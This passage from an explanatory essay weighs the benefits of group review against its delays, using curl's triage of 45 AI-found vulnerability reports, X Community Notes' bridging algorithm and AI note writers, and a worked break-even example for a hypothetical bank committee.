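One batch shows what the team's judgment was worth. On November 5, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a new service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Within two weeks the team had reached a first verdict on all of them, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes:

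- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Eleven of the bugs still had no fix. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed as real. Similarly, 41 of the 45 reports in this batch (91%) identified some problem, but curl's maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. Anthropic shortened its own queue by skipping the firms' review, but this left curl's volunteers to sort the vulnerabilities from the other bugs.

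The harm from waiting is harder to measure. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. That suggests most delays did little damage, though attackers may behave differently with unpatched flaws.

### Notes that wait for agreement

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X add context to misleading posts. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes. X shows a note to everyone only after raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so an AI-written note is a recommendation that a group must approve.

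The basic scoring model predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's generosity and iₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The last two terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of the scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm estimates all these values by finding the ones that best fit past ratings. A note qualifies if its iₙ is high enough, and the standard threshold in the basic model is 0.40.

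Suppose that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. One note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the first camp and 0.1 from the second. This gives iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.4, so the note stays hidden. Another note gets 0.7 from both camps, which gives iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0, so it appears. If nine of the first note's ten raters came from the first camp, its plain average would be 0.82, and it would have ranked higher than the second note in a simple vote. The rule therefore gives little weight to agreement among people who are likely to make the same mistakes.

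This protection takes time because the algorithm needs ratings from both sides. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note needs about ten ratings in practice. Of the notes without a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten, so a lack of ratings, not disagreement among raters, keeps many notes hidden. Even among human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, raters approved only 10.4% and rejected 9.0%.

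In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters approved 13.1% of a language model's notes and 18.0% of human notes. The approved human notes took a median of 5.9 hours to appear, and the AI notes took longer. The AI system submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The comparison therefore understates the quality of the AI notes. The model still had a higher approval rate than 85% of individual human writers, presumably because a few successful people write many of the human notes.

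Newer AI writers have done better. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that their own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026. Its notes used only 22% of all ratings, so it had nearly four times as many published notes per rating as all other writers combined. It saves raters' time by avoiding posts that few people will see and by deleting notes that get poor early ratings. X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit. A writer whose approvals exceed its rejections by 10% of its notes can submit 50 a day, and one with a 20% margin can submit 500. These limits keep the number of new notes closer to what raters can handle, whereas curl has no such control over the people who send it reports.

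AI writers helped raise the number of notes published each day by 86% in about a year, so the scheme had been limited by a shortage of notes as well as raters. Human writers have handled breaking news well, according to *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). Breaking news is also where a wait of several hours is likely to do the most harm.

Research that Miller and colleagues cite found that a note reduces later reposts by 46%. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts, half of them in the first six hours. An immediate note would prevent 460 reposts, while a note added after six hours would prevent only 230, so the wait loses half the benefit. The wait also keeps bad notes off the site, but nobody knows how many. In the field test, raters approved 13% of the AI notes and rejected about 1%, and they reached no verdict on the other 86%.

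X has since tried to use the waiting time to improve the notes. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its language model Grok drafts a note and contributors refine it through ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

### A break-even rule

An organisation can weigh the benefits of group review against the wait if it expresses both in money. Group review pays when

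error rate × extra errors caught × loss per error

is greater than

rate of correct advice × extra false overrides × benefit lost + cost of extra working time + cost of delay.

All amounts are averages per case, and "extra" means compared with the alternative, such as one reviewer. In the hypothetical bank, 10% of recommendations are wrong. The committee's rate of catching these errors is ten percentage points higher than a single officer's, but its rate of overruling correct recommendations is also five points higher.

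Suppose that a missed error costs the bank $20,000 and a false override costs $2,000. The committee's extra working time costs $40 a file, and each week of waiting costs $100 in lost business. The officer alone would decide almost at once. The extra errors the committee catches are worth 0.10 × 0.10 × $20,000 = $200 a file, and its extra false overrides cost 0.90 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $90 a file. If the committee can handle 20 files a week, the cost of delay depends on the length of the queue.

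| Files per week | Value of extra errors caught | False overrides | Working time | Waiting | Result per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $200 | $90 | $40 | $20 | $50 better than one officer |
| 19 | $200 | $90 | $40 | $100 | $30 worse than one officer |

The committee is equally good at spotting errors in both rows, but it stops being worthwhile at about 18.6 files a week. The rule counts each week of waiting as an equal loss, which is often wrong. The bakery loses nothing until the offer on its ovens expires, and then it loses the whole discount.

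### Reviewing only some cases

Averages can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose a fifth of the bank's 19 weekly files are large loans, for which a missed error costs $80,000 and a false override costs $6,000. For the small loans, the costs are $5,000 and $1,000, which leaves the overall averages unchanged.

| What the committee reviews | Files per week | Average time per file | Weekly result compared with one officer |
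|---|---|---|---|
| Every file | 19 | 1 week | $570 worse |
| Large loans only | 3.8 | 0.06 weeks | About $1,840 better |

For a small loan, review saves $50 by catching extra errors but costs $85 in false overrides and working time, not counting the cost of the wait. Reviewing small loans therefore loses money and also delays the large ones.

Sending the committee only disputed files saves even more time, but the committee then cannot catch any error the officer missed. Out of 1,000 files, she rejects 50 wrong recommendations and 45 correct ones, so the committee sees 95. It can restore the 45 correct recommendations, but it can also reverse her 50 correct rejections, and each of those mistakes does ten times as much harm as a false override. It would have to settle about 92% of disputes correctly to avoid doing more harm than good. Reviewing only disputes makes more sense when the first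 reviewers raise many false alarms, as in breast screening.

curl now selects by seriousness. Since October 26, 2026, its private security team has handled only reports of high or critical severity, and the rest go to a public tracker where anybody can help to assess them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He expects the amount of work per report to stay the same but hopes that more people will share it. In exchange, attackers can learn of the less serious flaws earlier.

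Selection works only if somebody can sort the cases correctly before the full review. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate the severity of a flaw, and Anthropic's 45 reports fit that pattern, since the only one rated medium turned out to be low. A bank can sort by loan size, which it knows in advance. If it sent the committee only the files on which the AI system had low confidence, the committee would not see the system's confident mistakes. The bank would need to check a random sample of the remaining files to estimate how many there were.
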